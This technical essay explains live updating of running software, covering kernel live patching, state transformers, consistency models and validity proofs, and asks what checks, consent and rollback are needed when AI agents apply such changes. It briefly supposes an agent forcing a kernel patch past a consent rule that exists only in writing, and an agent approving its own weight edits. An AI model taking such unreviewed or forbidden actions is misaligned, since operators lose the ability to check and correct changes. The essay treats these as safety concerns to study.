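# Safety conditions for AI systems that modify other running software

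## What changing running software involves

A live update changes a program's code, data or configuration while the program keeps running. The usual way to change software is to stop it, install the new version and start it again. This is fine for most programs but disruptive for a database, a busy web server or an operating system's kernel (the central program that manages the hardware for all the others). According to *Rebootless Kernel Updates* (Bhat, 2018), restarting a kernel takes time because the machine must shut down, boot and start every application again, and it also drops network connections and loses the results of long computations. *Kitsune*, by Hayden, Smith and colleagues, gives similar reasons for building a system that updates C programs as they run. A restart empties Memcached, a cache that keeps its data only in memory, and forces the database Redis to reload its contents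 slowly from disk.

AI agents now make live updates too. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands on a server. The software it changes is the target, and the person or organisation responsible for running it is the operator. The safety question is what someone must check, who must agree, and what must be reversible before an operator lets an agent make such a change.

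### Code, state and timing

Stopping a program discards its data in memory and any unfinished work. This loss also makes a restart convenient, because the new version begins in a condition its programmers planned for. A live update has to carry over the old program's state, which is the data it holds in memory and storage, including the record of which functions are in progress.

In *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update*, An, Ma and colleagues described a live update as catching the running program in some state, transforming that state into a proper state of the new program, and continuing from there. A live update therefore has three parts: the new code, the conversion of the existing state, and the timing of the switch. An error in any of them can cause trouble even when both versions are sound. An and colleagues thought that so few people used the technique mainly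 because a careless update can produce misbehaviour that neither version would show by itself.

A state transformer is the code that converts data from the old version's format to the format the new version needs. It can convert everything at the moment of the switch, or convert each item when the program first accesses it. *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (2025) found both approaches among systems for Java. Converting on first access avoids one long pause, but leaves the program with records in both formats for a while.

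An update point is a moment in a program's execution when it is allowed to switch versions. In Kitsune, the programmer marks update points by hand, normally at the top of a long-running loop, where the program has finished one piece of work and not yet begun the next. The programmer also has to specify where the new version should resume. For example, a server that switches in the middle of a client's session must return to that session rather than run the start-up code, which would reload the configuration and wipe the stored data.

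### A server that gains a quota

Consider a server that lets people transfer files. It keeps one record in memory for each open session, with the user's number and a count of the bytes sent so far, plus some spare room at the end. The new version limits how much each user may send, so it adds a quota field in the middle of the record:

```
old record:   user | bytes_sent | (spare)
new record:   user | quota      | bytes_sent
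```

The server runs several threads, which are separate strands of execution that share the same memory. To stop them from interfering with each other, it uses locks, each of which only one thread can hold at a time. One lock guards the table of all sessions, and each record has its own lock. The old function that counts bytes takes the table lock before the record lock, and the new version reverses that order.

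Suppose the switch comes while a thread is inside the old function, about to add 4,000 bytes to the count. In many live-update systems, a function that is already running finishes in its old version, and the next call uses the new one. The state transformer rewrites the record into the new layout. The old function's compiled code has the count's old position built in, so it still adds 4,000 to the second slot, which now holds the quota. The user's quota grows by 4,000 bytes and the transfer goes uncounted, but nothing crashes. *Safe and Timely Dynamic Updates for Multi-threaded Programs* (Neamtiu and Hicks, 2009) describes the same fault in a server whose event records gain a new first field. Old code that is still running reads a pointer to some text as the event's number.

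The locks can fail in a different way. Thread A is partway through the old function when thread B calls the new one for the same session:

| Step | Thread A (old function) | Thread B (new function) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes the table lock | |
| 2 | | takes the record lock |
| 3 | waits for the record lock | |
| 4 | | waits for the table lock |

Each thread now waits forever for the other, which is called a deadlock, and any thread that needs the table lock soon gets stuck too. Neither version would deadlock here by itself, because all its threads take the locks in the same order. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* page covers the kernel's facility for live patches, which replace individual functions while the kernel runs. It treats a changed lock order as one of the harder cases. All the affected functions have to switch together, and only once the locks are free.

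Suppose the timing is perfect but nobody converted the old records. The new code reads the second slot as the quota, but that slot still holds the old byte count, so someone who has sent 50 megabytes gets a quota of 50 megabytes. The new code then reads the byte count from the third slot, which was unused and could contain anything.

A state transformer that runs without error can still be wrong. For example, if it sets every quota to zero, every record has the right layout but every connected user is immediately over the limit. A compiler also can't decide what to do about a session that has already sent more than the new quota allows. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) describes a real case of this problem in the file server vsftpd, which began to limit the number of connections from one machine in version 1.1.2.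 Some machines might already be over the limit when the update arrives, and the programmer has to specify whether to keep all, some or none of their connections.

### Finding a safe moment

Forbidding the switch while any changed function is running would prevent the misread quota, but not every error. Neamtiu and Hicks showed this with a server whose old version writes a log entry at the end of one function and whose new version writes it at the start of the next. If the switch falls between the two calls, no changed function is running, so the rule allows it and the server logs the same event twice. They also cited a proof by the computer scientist Deepak Gupta that no automatic method can find a valid moment to switch in every case.

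A change can be unsafe because of something outside the software being changed. In an example from An and colleagues, a client fetches a login token from an authentication service and presents it a little later. If the service switches to an incompatible new version in between, the new version can't verify the token. Nothing in the service's own state shows this risk, because the client holds the token and hasn't presented it yet.

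This is why programmers mark a few update points. In the session server, the natural update point is the top of each thread's loop, where the thread is waiting for a request and holds no lock. But all the threads have to be at an update point at the same time, which may rarely happen on a busy server. Adding more update points makes this more likely but creates more situations to reason about. With two points per thread and ten threads, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Making each thread stop and wait at its update point is also risky, because if one stops while holding a lock that another needs, the other never reaches its update point.

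Strict timing rules may therefore prevent an urgent fix from ever going in. Neamtiu and Hicks avoided much of this problem by also allowing a switch wherever it would have the same effect as switching at a marked point. They tested this on thirteen updates from real releases of three servers, and the switch usually happened in less than ten milliseconds. With simpler methods, some of the same updates took seconds and some never took effect.

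### What an agent can change

Agents already have access to most kinds of running software. Shirudo, a security platform that Cisco and OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets an agent write code that blocks or replaces a vulnerable part of a kernel function or an ordinary process (a running program), according to Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*. Microsoft offers an agent for operations work in its Azure cloud that can run any command an engineer could type into the Azure command line, including commands that change configuration settings or update a deployed application.

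A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off without new code. LaunchDarkly, which sells flag-management software, lets an agent flip one in response to a plain-English request. Flipping a flag is a smaller change than patching a kernel and often much safer, but it still involves the same three parts. If the session server's quota check is behind a flag, the code is already in place, but sessions that opened before the flip may have no quota set, and a request in progress may read the flag once before the change and once after.

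The target can also be another agent. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt (its standing instructions), its memory, the tools it can call and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists weights, memory entries, tool definitions, skill libraries and workflow rules among the things that self-evolving agents now update from their own experience. Some of these updates happen mid-task. *Sleep-time agents*, by the software company Letta, describes a background agent that edits a working agent's memory, by default after every five steps the working agent takes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced dreaming, a feature that reorganises agents' memory between sessions, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes.

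Weights also change while a model is in use. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, deploys a new version of its Composer model about every five hours. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, without any training, and became significantly better at problems it had never seen.

An update can arrive while an agent is partway through a task, just as it can arrive while a function is still running. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's developers found this problem in their research system, whose agents could be midway through long pieces of work when a new version was released. The developers kept the old and new versions running side by side and moved traffic across gradually. The older remedy is to wait for quiescence, when a component has no unfinished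 exchange and will start none.

### What is new when the author is an agent

Research on live updating assumed that a careful person would mark the update points, write the state transformer and think through what would happen at each point. With Kitsune, this work took 53 to 159 lines of changes per program, covering months or years of releases, so it was small but required understanding. *Patchlings* (2026), a live-patching system for the small processors in cars, still assumes people deliberately designing and testing each patch, rather than software generating patches from code changes.

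An agent may write a change, judge whether it is good and apply it without anyone else reviewing it. In one version of the experiment on self-edited weights, the model tested its edit on practice problems that had been set aside, then chose whether to submit or withdraw it. If it submitted the edit, the edited model replaced the one in use. This testing is a real check, but it isn't independent, because the model judges its own edit.

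It is unclear how far such an examiner can be trusted. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in real open-source applications running under load, across 20 tasks. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time, and the failures included incomplete repairs and regressions that made the system unsafe. An agent working alone would have to notice these failures itself.

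The number of changes also matters. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents already write most code and that they should also investigate incidents and fix what they can, with engineers stepping in when an agent gets stuck. He is building a product that does this, so he has an interest in the answer, but his report of teams where one engineer ships ten or more changes a day is plausible. If one change in a hundred is faulty, an operator making two changes a week gets about one fault a year, while an operator making a hundred a day gets about one a day. At the faster rate, the operator needs a way to deal with faults that doesn't depend on a person having time to think.

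### Three guarantees

Verification means establishing, by proof or mechanical check, that a change has a stated property, such as that no old function ever accesses a converted record. The property then holds in every case the proof or check covers, but it may be the wrong property to check. For example, the transformer that sets every quota to zero would pass a check on record layouts.

Consent means that someone with the authority to do so has approved a change or a defined class of changes. Microsoft's operations agent can work either way. In review mode, it proposes an infrastructure change and waits for an administrator to approve it. In autonomous mode, it acts at once under a plan or task that someone set up beforehand. Consent does not guarantee that the change works, or that the person approving it would have noticed an error such as two locks in the wrong order.

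Rollback means returning the target to its earlier version in a usable state. It can end a fault once somebody has found it, but it doesn't necessarily undo what the fault has already done. Rolling back is also a live update itself, so it requires converting records and finding a safe moment to make the change. The Patchlings design leaves full support for withdrawing a patch to future work, partly because it is unclear whether to restore the data a patch has modified and what to do if the patch is running at the time.

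Researchers and engineers disagree about how much weight each of these should carry. On the strictest view, nobody should apply a change until a proof or mechanical check has shown it to be correct. Many engineers would say it is enough to test the change, release it gradually from a small share of machines, and have a reliable way to undo it. Others want an accountable person to authorise each change, even if it has passed every test. There is also a case for having agents avoid live updates and instead build a fresh copy of the system, move the work to it and shut the old one down.

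## How live patching switches a running kernel from old code to new

Several companies, including Oracle, SUSE, Red Hat and Amazon, supply live patches for the Linux kernel, mainly to close security holes. *Kernel Livepatching* (Lawrence and de Souza, 2024) counted 498 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2024 by 8 May. Few operators can restart their machines that often. *An update on live kernel patching* (Edge, 2017) reports a talk by Jiri Kosina, a kernel developer at SUSE, who said that data centres plan outages many months ahead and that a live patch is a stopgap until the next one. He didn't see live patching as a way to replace a kernel piece by piece over the years.

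Live patches replace whole functions because a function nearly always has a single entry point, at its start, where the kernel can divert calls to the new version. Deciding when each thread may move from the old code to the new is harder, and the rule for this is called the consistency model.

### How Ksplice prepares a patch

Ksplice was an early live-patching system for Linux, and later systems borrowed much of its design. Arnold's MIT master's thesis, *Ksplice* (2008), describes step by step how it works. Ksplice needs the source code of the running kernel and an ordinary source patch. It builds the kernel twice, once without the patch and once with it, and compares the object code (the machine instructions the compiler produces). Any function whose object code differs goes into the live patch.

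Comparing object code reveals changed functions that comparing source text would miss. Compilers often inline a short function, which means they copy its instructions into the functions that call it, so replacing only the original leaves vulnerable copies elsewhere. A change to a shared definition can also alter many functions whose own text stays the same. For example, if a programmer widens a number from 32 bits to 64, every function that handles the number may compile differently.

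The object code can also contain unnecessary differences. If the compiler packs a file's functions together, lengthening one moves the others and changes the distances in their jump instructions. Ksplice therefore has the compiler put each function in its own section, so that most of the remaining differences come from the patch.

The fresh build may still not match the kernel in memory. For example, a different compiler version may have inlined a function in the running kernel but not in the new build. Comparing the unpatched and patched builds would then miss a vulnerable copy of that function. Ksplice therefore compares the unpatched build with the code in memory, byte by byte, for every source file that the patch affects. Arnold called this run-pre matching. If Ksplice finds an unexpected difference, it aborts the update.

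The matching also helps to find addresses. Two unrelated functions in Linux, one in a device driver and one in the networking code, both had the name `raw_ioctl`. If only the networking code were loaded, a tool that went by name alone would replace the wrong function. But the code in memory already holds the right address, in a slightly disguised form. A call instruction on an x86 processor stores the distance to the function it calls:

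```
stored value = A + S - P
S = stored value + P - A
```

Here S is the function's address, P is the address where the distance is stored, and A is a fixed adjustment, usually −4. If A is −4 and the distance stored at address 5,000 is 2,996, the function must be at 2,996 + 5,000 + 4 = 8,000. This method was useful because nine of the 42 patches that Ksplice applied in Arnold's first evaluation involved names that were ambiguous or missing.

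### Stopping every processor

To switch the kernel from old code to new, Ksplice starts a top-priority thread on every processor so that nothing else can run. One processor then examines each thread's call stack, the record of functions that have started and not yet returned. The switch goes ahead only if no thread is executing a function that the patch replaces or is due to return to one, a condition called activeness safety.

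The check has to cover all the affected functions together. Suppose a patch changes the information that one function passes to another. If the kernel switched to the new code while the old caller was halfway through, the caller could pass the old kind of information to the new function. Ksplice avoids this by waiting until both functions have finished.

When the check succeeds, Ksplice overwrites the start of each old function with a jump to its replacement and lets the processors resume. On x86 the jump takes five bytes. Bhat put the pause at 0.7 milliseconds. When the check fails, Ksplice tries again after a short delay, and after several failures it gives up. Arnold, Kaseorg and Abbott (2008) listed a separate error code for each reason to abort in the documentation they submitted with the code. If an affected function was always in use, Ksplice also reports which program was using it.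 Giving up leaves the old code in place and gives someone a reason they can act on, which would be useful in any tool that an agent runs unattended.

Ksplice can't replace a function that is always on some thread's stack. One such function is `schedule`, the main function of the kernel's scheduler, because threads sleep inside it.

In the session server described earlier, activeness safety would prevent both the deadlock and the misread quota, because no thread could be counting bytes when the switch happened.

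### Ksplice on 64 security patches

Arnold and Kaashoek (2009) tested Ksplice on all 64 significant security patches for Linux on 32-bit x86 processors from May 2005 to May 2008. Ksplice could apply 56 of them (88%) without additional code, and the other eight with an average of about 17 additional lines each.

Changes to data were the main obstacle. Arnold's earlier evaluation covered 50 patches, up to December 2007, and Ksplice couldn't apply eight of them. All eight changed data; six altered an initial value and two added a field to a record. Replacing the code that sets an initial value doesn't change data the kernel has already set up. Corbet (2008), in *Ksplice and kreplace*, gave the example of some drivers that had failed to set a protective flag on regions of memory. New driver code would protect only future regions, so the Ksplice developers had to write a small state transformer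 by hand. Its functions found the existing regions and set the flag on them while the processors were stopped.

The results are good evidence about security fixes, which tend to be small, but much weaker evidence about larger changes. Of the 50 patches in the earlier evaluation, 30 changed five lines or fewer. The standard for success in that evaluation was also modest. Ksplice had to apply the patch, and the kernel had to show no problems while it compiled another kernel and handled network traffic. For two vulnerabilities, Arnold also had working attack code and confirmed that the patch stopped the attack.

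Even the automatic cases relied on one human judgement, made beforehand, that the patch didn't change the meaning of any data structure. Arnold expected this to take no more than a few minutes for most security patches. An agent working alone would have to make the judgement itself.

### All tasks at once or one at a time

Oracle acquired Ksplice in 2011 and closed its source code. SUSE and Red Hat each developed an open alternative. SUSE proposed kGraft to the kernel community on 30 April 2014, and Red Hat proposed kpatch the next day. Both used ftrace, a kernel tracing facility. The compiler leaves five bytes free at the start of each traceable function, and the kernel can fill them with a call to a handler that diverts execution to the replacement function.

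The two systems differed in when they switched to the new code. Like Ksplice, kpatch stopped the processors and examined the stacks of all tasks (Linux's term for threads). If it found an affected function on any stack, it let the machine resume and tried again later. All tasks switched at once, so old and new functions never ran side by side. But even an idle machine paused for a few milliseconds, and a busy one might need many attempts.

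kGraft never stopped the machine. It switched each task separately, when the task crossed the boundary between the kernel and an ordinary program. A task does this whenever it makes a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, and again when the call returns. The handler then sent that task to the new functions, while tasks that hadn't yet crossed still got the old ones. According to Edge, all tasks normally switched within milliseconds. Some threads belong to the kernel and never leave it, so programmers had to mark safe points in their loops, much like the update points in Kitsune.

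Josh Poimboeuf of Red Hat objected that kGraft let old and new functions run at the same time on the same data, so a new function could change the data in a way an old one didn't expect. Kosina (2014) replied on the kernel mailing list that kpatch couldn't simply switch to a new data format either, because someone would have to find and convert every affected structure in memory. With kGraft, he suggested, a programmer could first move every task to a temporary "band-aid" function that handled both formats. Once no old code was running, a second patch could install a function that expected only the new format. He accepted that a person would have to inspect such a patch under either system.

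Pavlik (2014), the director of SUSE Labs, compared the designs by what execution has to leave before a switch and how much switches together:

| Design | Execution must first leave | What switches together |
|---|---|---|
| Initial shared code for Linux | the function | one function |
| Ksplice and kpatch | all the patched functions | the whole kernel |
| kGraft | the kernel | one thread |
| Pavlik's proposal | all the patched functions | one thread |

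Pavlik preferred his own combination because it would finish quickly and programmers wouldn't have to mark safe points in kernel threads. The kernel developers merged the initial code in February 2015 without a consistency model to keep old and new functions apart. Two years later, they added a model based on his proposal. According to Linux kernel documentation from that time, this model was the foundation for handling the roughly 10% of security patches that change the meaning of functions or data.

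This hybrid, called livepatch, checks stacks as kpatch did, but without stopping the machine. It also switches tasks at the kernel boundary, as kGraft did. Checking a stack is safe only if the kernel can read it accurately. The existing debugging records proved slow and unreliable, so Poimboeuf created a new method. The kernel developers still don't consider live patching fully supported on processor architectures where Linux lacks reliable stack traces.

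### One patch in transition

Lawrence and de Souza demonstrated livepatch with a very small patch. Linux has a file that shows the kernel's startup options, and their patch replaces the function that produces this text with one that prints a different message. The administrator loads the patch as a module, which is code that the kernel can add while running. The kernel finds the old function by name, sets up the diversion and marks every task as pending.

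The kernel then checks each task. If a sleeping task has no affected function on its stack, the kernel clears the task's mark, and the task uses the new function from then on. If any marks are left, the kernel waits a second and tries again. In the demonstration, the transition took 1.5 seconds, and the machine kept working throughout.

A busier machine shows why this can take longer. Suppose a patch changes the function that reads files from a network disk, and consider three tasks:

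- A web server is asleep, waiting for a connection. Its stack contains no affected function, so it switches on the first pass.
- A simulation is computing without calling the kernel. It switches when a hardware interrupt next takes over its processor, just before the kernel returns to the program.
- A backup job is asleep inside the old read function because the disk has stopped responding. It can't switch yet.

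Every 15 seconds the kernel sends a fake signal to the tasks that have not yet switched to the new code. This wakes them without delivering a real signal, so they can leave the kernel and switch. But tasks waiting for a disk often sleep in a state that no signal can interrupt, and a patch can stay in transition indefinitely. Kosina expected very long disk waits to be uncommon, and in 2016 he saw no better solution than to describe the possible delay in the Linux kernel documentation.

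Until the backup job switches, it runs the old code while the other two tasks run the new code. This may be harmless, as SUSE did not consider it a security issue when sleeping processes used old functions under kGraft. The bigger problem may be that a stuck job blocks the next patch, however urgent, because only one patch can be in transition at a time.

### Cancelling or forcing the transition

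The kernel provides a file for each task that shows whether the task has switched, so the administrator can identify the backup job. The administrator can then wait, or cancel the switch by writing 0 to the patch's `enabled` file. If they cancel, tasks that have already switched move back to the old code under the same checks.

They can also write 1 to the patch's `force` file. The kernel then clears every remaining mark and treats the backup job as switched, although it is still inside the old function. If the disk recovers, the job continues in the old function, but any affected function it calls from there will be the new version. Activeness safety is supposed to prevent this mixture of old and new code. Whether it causes harm depends on the patch and on which function the job was sleeping in.

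After a forced transition, a task may still be asleep in old code, so the kernel permanently disables the removal of patch modules. Later live patches may also do more harm. The Linux kernel documentation recommends considering cancelling the transition before forcing it. After a forced transition, it recommends planning a restart and applying no more live patches.

Administrators are also supposed to collect the stack traces of the blocked tasks and get clearance from the patch's distributor before forcing anything. The kernel doesn't check for this clearance, so the consent requirement exists only in writing. An agent with administrator rights and instructions to install a patch could force it with one command. An operator who wants to enforce the rule would have to block the agent's access to that file.

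### Withdrawing and replacing patches

An administrator can withdraw a finished patch much as they would cancel an unfinished one. The tasks move back to the old functions, and once they all have, the administrator can remove the module. This restores the old code but not any data that the new functions have changed.

Machines that run for a long time may need dozens of fixes, several of which may change the same function. If each fix is a separate patch, someone has to track their order. A cumulative patch avoids this by including every change still wanted from earlier patches and replacing those patches in a single transition. The Linux kernel documentation's *Atomic Replace & Cumulative Patches* page recommends this form for every released patch, partly because it makes clear which code is in use.

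Going back from one cumulative patch to an older one can be dangerous. A patch may contain callbacks, which are code that the kernel runs when it applies or removes the patch, for example to adjust data. When one cumulative patch replaces another, the kernel runs only the incoming patch's callbacks, and an older patch may lack the code to undo what the newer patch's callbacks did. Going back is safe if neither patch makes changes through callbacks.

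### Adding data to existing records

Some fixes need to add a field to existing records. One fix to Linux's wireless networking code, for example, added a lock to the record for each connected station. Corbet thought it impractical to replace such records in a running kernel, because someone would have to find every pointer to them. Ksplice instead put the new fields in a separate "shadow" structure, and livepatch has a similar feature called shadow variables. The original record keeps its size and layout, and the new code finds the extra data in a table, using the record's address and an identifying number.

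In the session server, storing the quota separately would keep the byte count in its old position, so an old function that was still running would add its 4,000 bytes to the right place.

The programmer still has to decide when to create the extra data. The Linux kernel documentation's *Shadow Variables* page shows two ways to write the wireless fix. In the first, the patch creates a lock whenever the kernel creates a record. Records that existed before the patch have no lock, so the new code skips locking for them, and the original fault remains until the kernel discards those records. In the second, the patch creates a lock when the new code first needs it, so older records get one too.

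Shadow variables start at zero unless the programmer chooses another value, and in the session server a starting value of zero would bring back the zero-quota error. Corbet expected Ksplice's version of the procedure to be tedious and carry a significant risk of new bugs, although patches rarely needed it.

### Code that livepatch can't replace

Because livepatch relies on ftrace, it can only replace functions that have the free space at the start. Kernel developers leave this space out of some low-level code, and one of the 2023 security fixes that Lawrence and de Souza discussed was in such a file. The patch author may then have to replace a function further up the chain of calls. To patch an inlined function, the author has to replace every function that contains a copy of it. Livepatch can't change hand-written assembly code, although Ksplice could.

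A live patch can also interfere with monitoring. Engineers sometimes place a probe inside a kernel function to record what it does. Once the kernel diverts calls to the new version, a probe in the old one no longer fires, so an operator cannot rely on it to detect a bad patch.

### What the consistency model guarantees

Livepatch guarantees that each task uses either the old versions of all the affected functions or the new versions of all of them, unless somebody forces the transition. Two tasks can still use different versions at the same time while they share data and locks.

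The session server's deadlock could still happen under this model, with thread A on the old version and thread B already on the new one. Ksplice and the original kpatch would have made B wait until A had finished. If a patch only corrects one function that took locks in a different order from all the others, running both versions at once is no worse than running the unpatched kernel, but if it reverses the order everywhere, the transition can cause a deadlock. Kosina acknowledged in his 2017 talk that deadlocks would be hard to avoid when a patch changed the locking rules.

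The consistency model also does not ensure that the new code is correct, since a faulty function goes through the same transition as a good one. Engineers at Oracle found a security fix for a graphics driver that Ksplice could have applied as written. It would have fixed nothing, because the changed code ran only when the driver loaded, which had already happened on a running machine. For this reason, they inspect every patch individually, even when Ksplice can convert it automatically.

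Better tools make it easier to skip that inspection. Molnar (2025), in *objtool changes for v6.19*, submitted klp-build for inclusion in Linux. This tool turns an ordinary source patch into a live patch. It builds the kernel twice and detects the changed functions, much as Ksplice did (Poimboeuf, 2025, *livepatch/klp-build*). It replaces an older tool from the kpatch project. That project's guide for patch authors warns that it is "a very dangerous assumption" to think a patch is safe because it builds successfully, and an agent could easily make the same mistake.

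Suppliers also test their live patches. Ubuntu's *Patch lifecycle* describes loading each patch on a virtual machine running the kernel it was written for, then checking that the patched kernel still passes every regression test the original passed. These tests can reveal a patch that breaks something, but the graphics fix that changed nothing would have passed them all.

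## The view that a change must be proved correct first

Under the strictest view of live updating, an operator should apply a change only after a proof or a mechanical check has established that the updated program will behave correctly in every situation. Neither a consistency model nor a supplier's tests can establish this.

The case for this view is strongest when an AI agent writes the change. An operator often can't tell whether the agent has understood the change or been misled by something it read, but may not need to know if a small trusted program can check the agent's proof. Checking a proof means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, which is routine even when the proof was very hard to find. The operator can therefore rely on the proved property even if the change and its proof came from a careless or hostile author.

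A proof also covers cases that tests are unlikely to reach. An update may fail only when several threads are at particular points at the moment of the switch, and a test run tries very few of the combinations. A proof checker applies the same checks to the hundredth change of the day as to the first. But these proofs require a machine-checkable definition of a correct update.

### Gupta's definition of a valid update

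The simplest definition of a correct update is that the updated program must behave exactly as the old one did. Hayden and colleagues trace this idea to Kramer and Magee, and cite Bloom and Day's objection that it is too restrictive because people update programs to fix bugs and add features.

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, gave a looser definition, called validity. Suppose the old program is in state s when the switch happens, and the state transformer T converts this to T(s). The update is valid if the new program, continuing from T(s), eventually reaches a state it could also have reached from a normal start with some sequence of inputs. Before then, it may pass through states that neither version would reach alone.

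This definition rules out the deadlock in the session server. The new version never deadlocks by itself, and a deadlocked server can't recover, so the updated server never reaches a state that the new version could reach.

The definition is less helpful with the misread quota, where the old function adds bytes to the wrong field. If administrators can give each user any quota, the update is valid despite the error, because the new version could have reached the same state by itself with a slightly larger quota and a slightly smaller count. If all users have the same fixed quota, the new version could never have produced this record. The update is still valid if the session closes, because the error then disappears from the server's state.

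A session that is already over its quota causes the opposite problem. Suppose the new version never lets a count exceed the quota. If the server keeps the old session and it stays open forever, the update is invalid, even if the operator wants to keep the session. Hayden and colleagues made this objection using vsftpd's limit on connections from one machine. They also noted that the definition would allow an update that closed every connection, although an operator willing to do that could just restart the server. An and colleagues likewise considered validity insufficient for correctness, because it ignores what the system is required to do.

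### Why no algorithm can decide validity

Gupta and colleagues proved that validity is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can give the right answer for every possible update. One way to see why is through Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

Take any program Q. Write a new version of the server that contains Q and a flag, which is always off when the server starts normally. Then write a state transformer that turns the flag on. After the switch, the server does this:

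```
if the flag is on:
    run Q
    discard Q's data
    turn the flag off
continue as a normal server
```

While the flag is on, the server is in a state that the new version could never reach by itself. If Q finishes, the server returns to normal and the update is valid, but if Q runs forever, the update is invalid. An algorithm that could always decide validity could therefore decide whether any program Q finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

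People can still prove that particular updates are valid, but an automatic checker that never accepts an invalid update must sometimes reject a valid one or fail to answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed sufficient conditions for procedural languages, in which programs consist of procedures that call one another. Any update that meets a sufficient condition is valid, but some valid updates don't meet it.

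For the session server, it would be enough to switch when every thread is waiting for a request, no user is over the limit, and the transformer gives each session its configured quota and its true byte count. The new version could have reached that state by serving the same clients from the beginning. *Increasing system availability through on-line software version change* (Gupta and Jalote, 1993) describes an earlier system for C programs that also waited for suitable conditions. The system started the new version as a separate process, monitored the old one until the conditions held, and then transferred the state and control.

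### Keeping old code away from new data

A narrower property is easier to check. The basic error in the misread quota example is that old code uses a record after the transformer has changed its layout. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues called the absence of such errors con-freeness. It requires that, after an update changes a data type, no code that relies on the old representation uses an updated value "concretely". Reading a field or calling a function is a concrete use because it depends on the details of the type. Old code may still safely pass a record along without looking inside it.

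Con-freeness is less restrictive than activeness safety, the rule that no changed function may be in progress during the switch. Con-freeness allows an old function to be in progress, as long as it will not use the details of the changed data again.

One of their examples is a small kernel that handles network requests. For each request, it looks up a handler function and then calls it:

```
find the handler for this connection
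    -- update point A
call the handler with three arguments
    -- update point B
return the result
```

Suppose an update adds a fourth argument for security information. At point A, the transformer would replace the handler with one that expects four arguments, but the old code would still call it with three. At point B, the old code has already called the handler and only has to return the result, so the switch is safe. The next request uses only the new code.

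When an update is applied, a system could check whether it is safe by examining the code still to run, the stack and the rest of the program's memory. Stoyle and colleagues thought such a check would be difficult to build and its results hard to predict. If it failed, an operator might not know whether to try again in a second or whether the update could never succeed. They therefore designed an analysis that runs in advance and labels each update point with the types that might be unsafe to change there. The running system then rejects any update that changes one of those types at that point.

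Stoyle and colleagues also studied how real programs change. Over 14 releases of vsftpd, programmers changed the body of a function 332 times without changing its type (the kinds of data it takes and returns), and changed a function's type only 11 times. In 27 releases of OpenSSH, the figures were 2,673 and 195. Most changes therefore leave the type alone and are easier to handle, but an update system that can't handle changed types will soon reach a release it can't install. Using their method, Stoyle and colleagues built and applied updates covering more than three years of releases for each of vsftpd, OpenSSH's server and the routing program Zebra. This required updating main loops while they were running, which activeness safety forbids.

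*A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions*, by Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues, described activeness safety and con-freeness as the two most significant safety checks for live updates. But con-freeness only concerns types, so the zero-quota transformer would pass, as would the update that makes a server log the same event twice. The analysis also assumes a single thread. Stoyle and colleagues sketched an extension in which all threads would wait for each other at update points, which carries the risks of delay and deadlock described earlier.

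### Specifying what clients should see

Hayden and colleagues concluded that no general definition would capture what people want from an update. They proposed that programmers specify the particular properties that matter from the point of view of a client using the program. A client-oriented specification looks like a test, but leaves some details open. For example, a test might store the number 7 under the key 3 and check that it is still there. The specification would require any value stored under any key to still be there after any sequence of other operations that doesn't overwrite it, whenever the update happened.

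They found that most specifications fell into three categories, which they illustrated with a program that stores values under keys:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-compatible | behaviour that should stay the same | a value stored before the update is still there afterwards |
| Post-update | behaviour that is new or corrected | once an update has added a delete command, a deleted key is gone |
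| Conformable | the same behaviour through a changed interface | when an update adds named sections, existing entries appear in the default section |

Programmers can often derive these specifications mechanically from ones they have written for a single version. They can also write specifications outside these categories, such as one stating which existing connections vsftpd should keep. For the session server, a useful specification would require that a user well below the configured limit can still send a small file after the update. The zero-quota transformer would violate this specification.

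Existing verification tools examine one program at a time and know nothing about live updates. Hayden and colleagues got round this by merging the old version, the new version and the state transformer into one ordinary program. For the session server, the merged program would work like this:

```
count_bytes(session, n):
    if updated: count_bytes_new(session, n)
    else:       count_bytes_old(session, n)

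at each update point in the old code:
    if not updated, and the tool chooses to update now:
        updated = true
        convert_all_records()
```

The tool checks both updating and not updating at every update point, so it covers every permitted moment for the switch. As in a real update, a function that has already started continues in its old version, but any calls it makes after the switch go to the new versions. Hayden and colleagues proved that the merged program satisfies its specifications if and only if the updating program does. The proof covers a simplified, single-threaded language.

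The method has been tried with two tools, Otter and Thor. Otter is a symbolic executor, which runs a program with unknown values in place of specific inputs and explores the paths those values could lead to. It is fairly easy to use but may not cover every case. Thor can prove that a property always holds, but it needs more manual work and handles only smaller programs.

Otter handled every example, including six updates to Redis, which then had about 12,000 lines of code. Each example often took less than a minute. Thor verified several updates to two small programs written for the experiment, but Redis was too large for it. Checking a merged program took about four times as long as checking one version, mainly because each update point created more paths to explore, each of which might run the state transformer.

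While writing an update that turned a collection with duplicates into one without, Hayden and colleagues accidentally wrote a transformer that could follow an invalid pointer when removing a duplicate. The tool Thor detected the error. For Redis, the researchers deliberately left out transformers or put simple errors in them, and another tool, Otter, detected the problem every time.

These results are encouraging, but the Redis checks were closer to very thorough testing than to proof. To keep the checks manageable, Hayden and colleagues limited the "any other operations" in a specification to a single operation from a relevant subset. They also called the server's functions directly, which left the main loop and the networking code unchecked. Even on the small programs, Thor couldn't prove everything. It proved that the duplicate-removing transformer kept every distinct element, but not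 that it left only one copy of each.

### Finding a safe moment while the program runs

Checking every update point in advance can be too cautious, because a point may be safe at some times and unsafe at others. An and colleagues addressed this with a monitor that checks the program as it runs to determine when it can switch.

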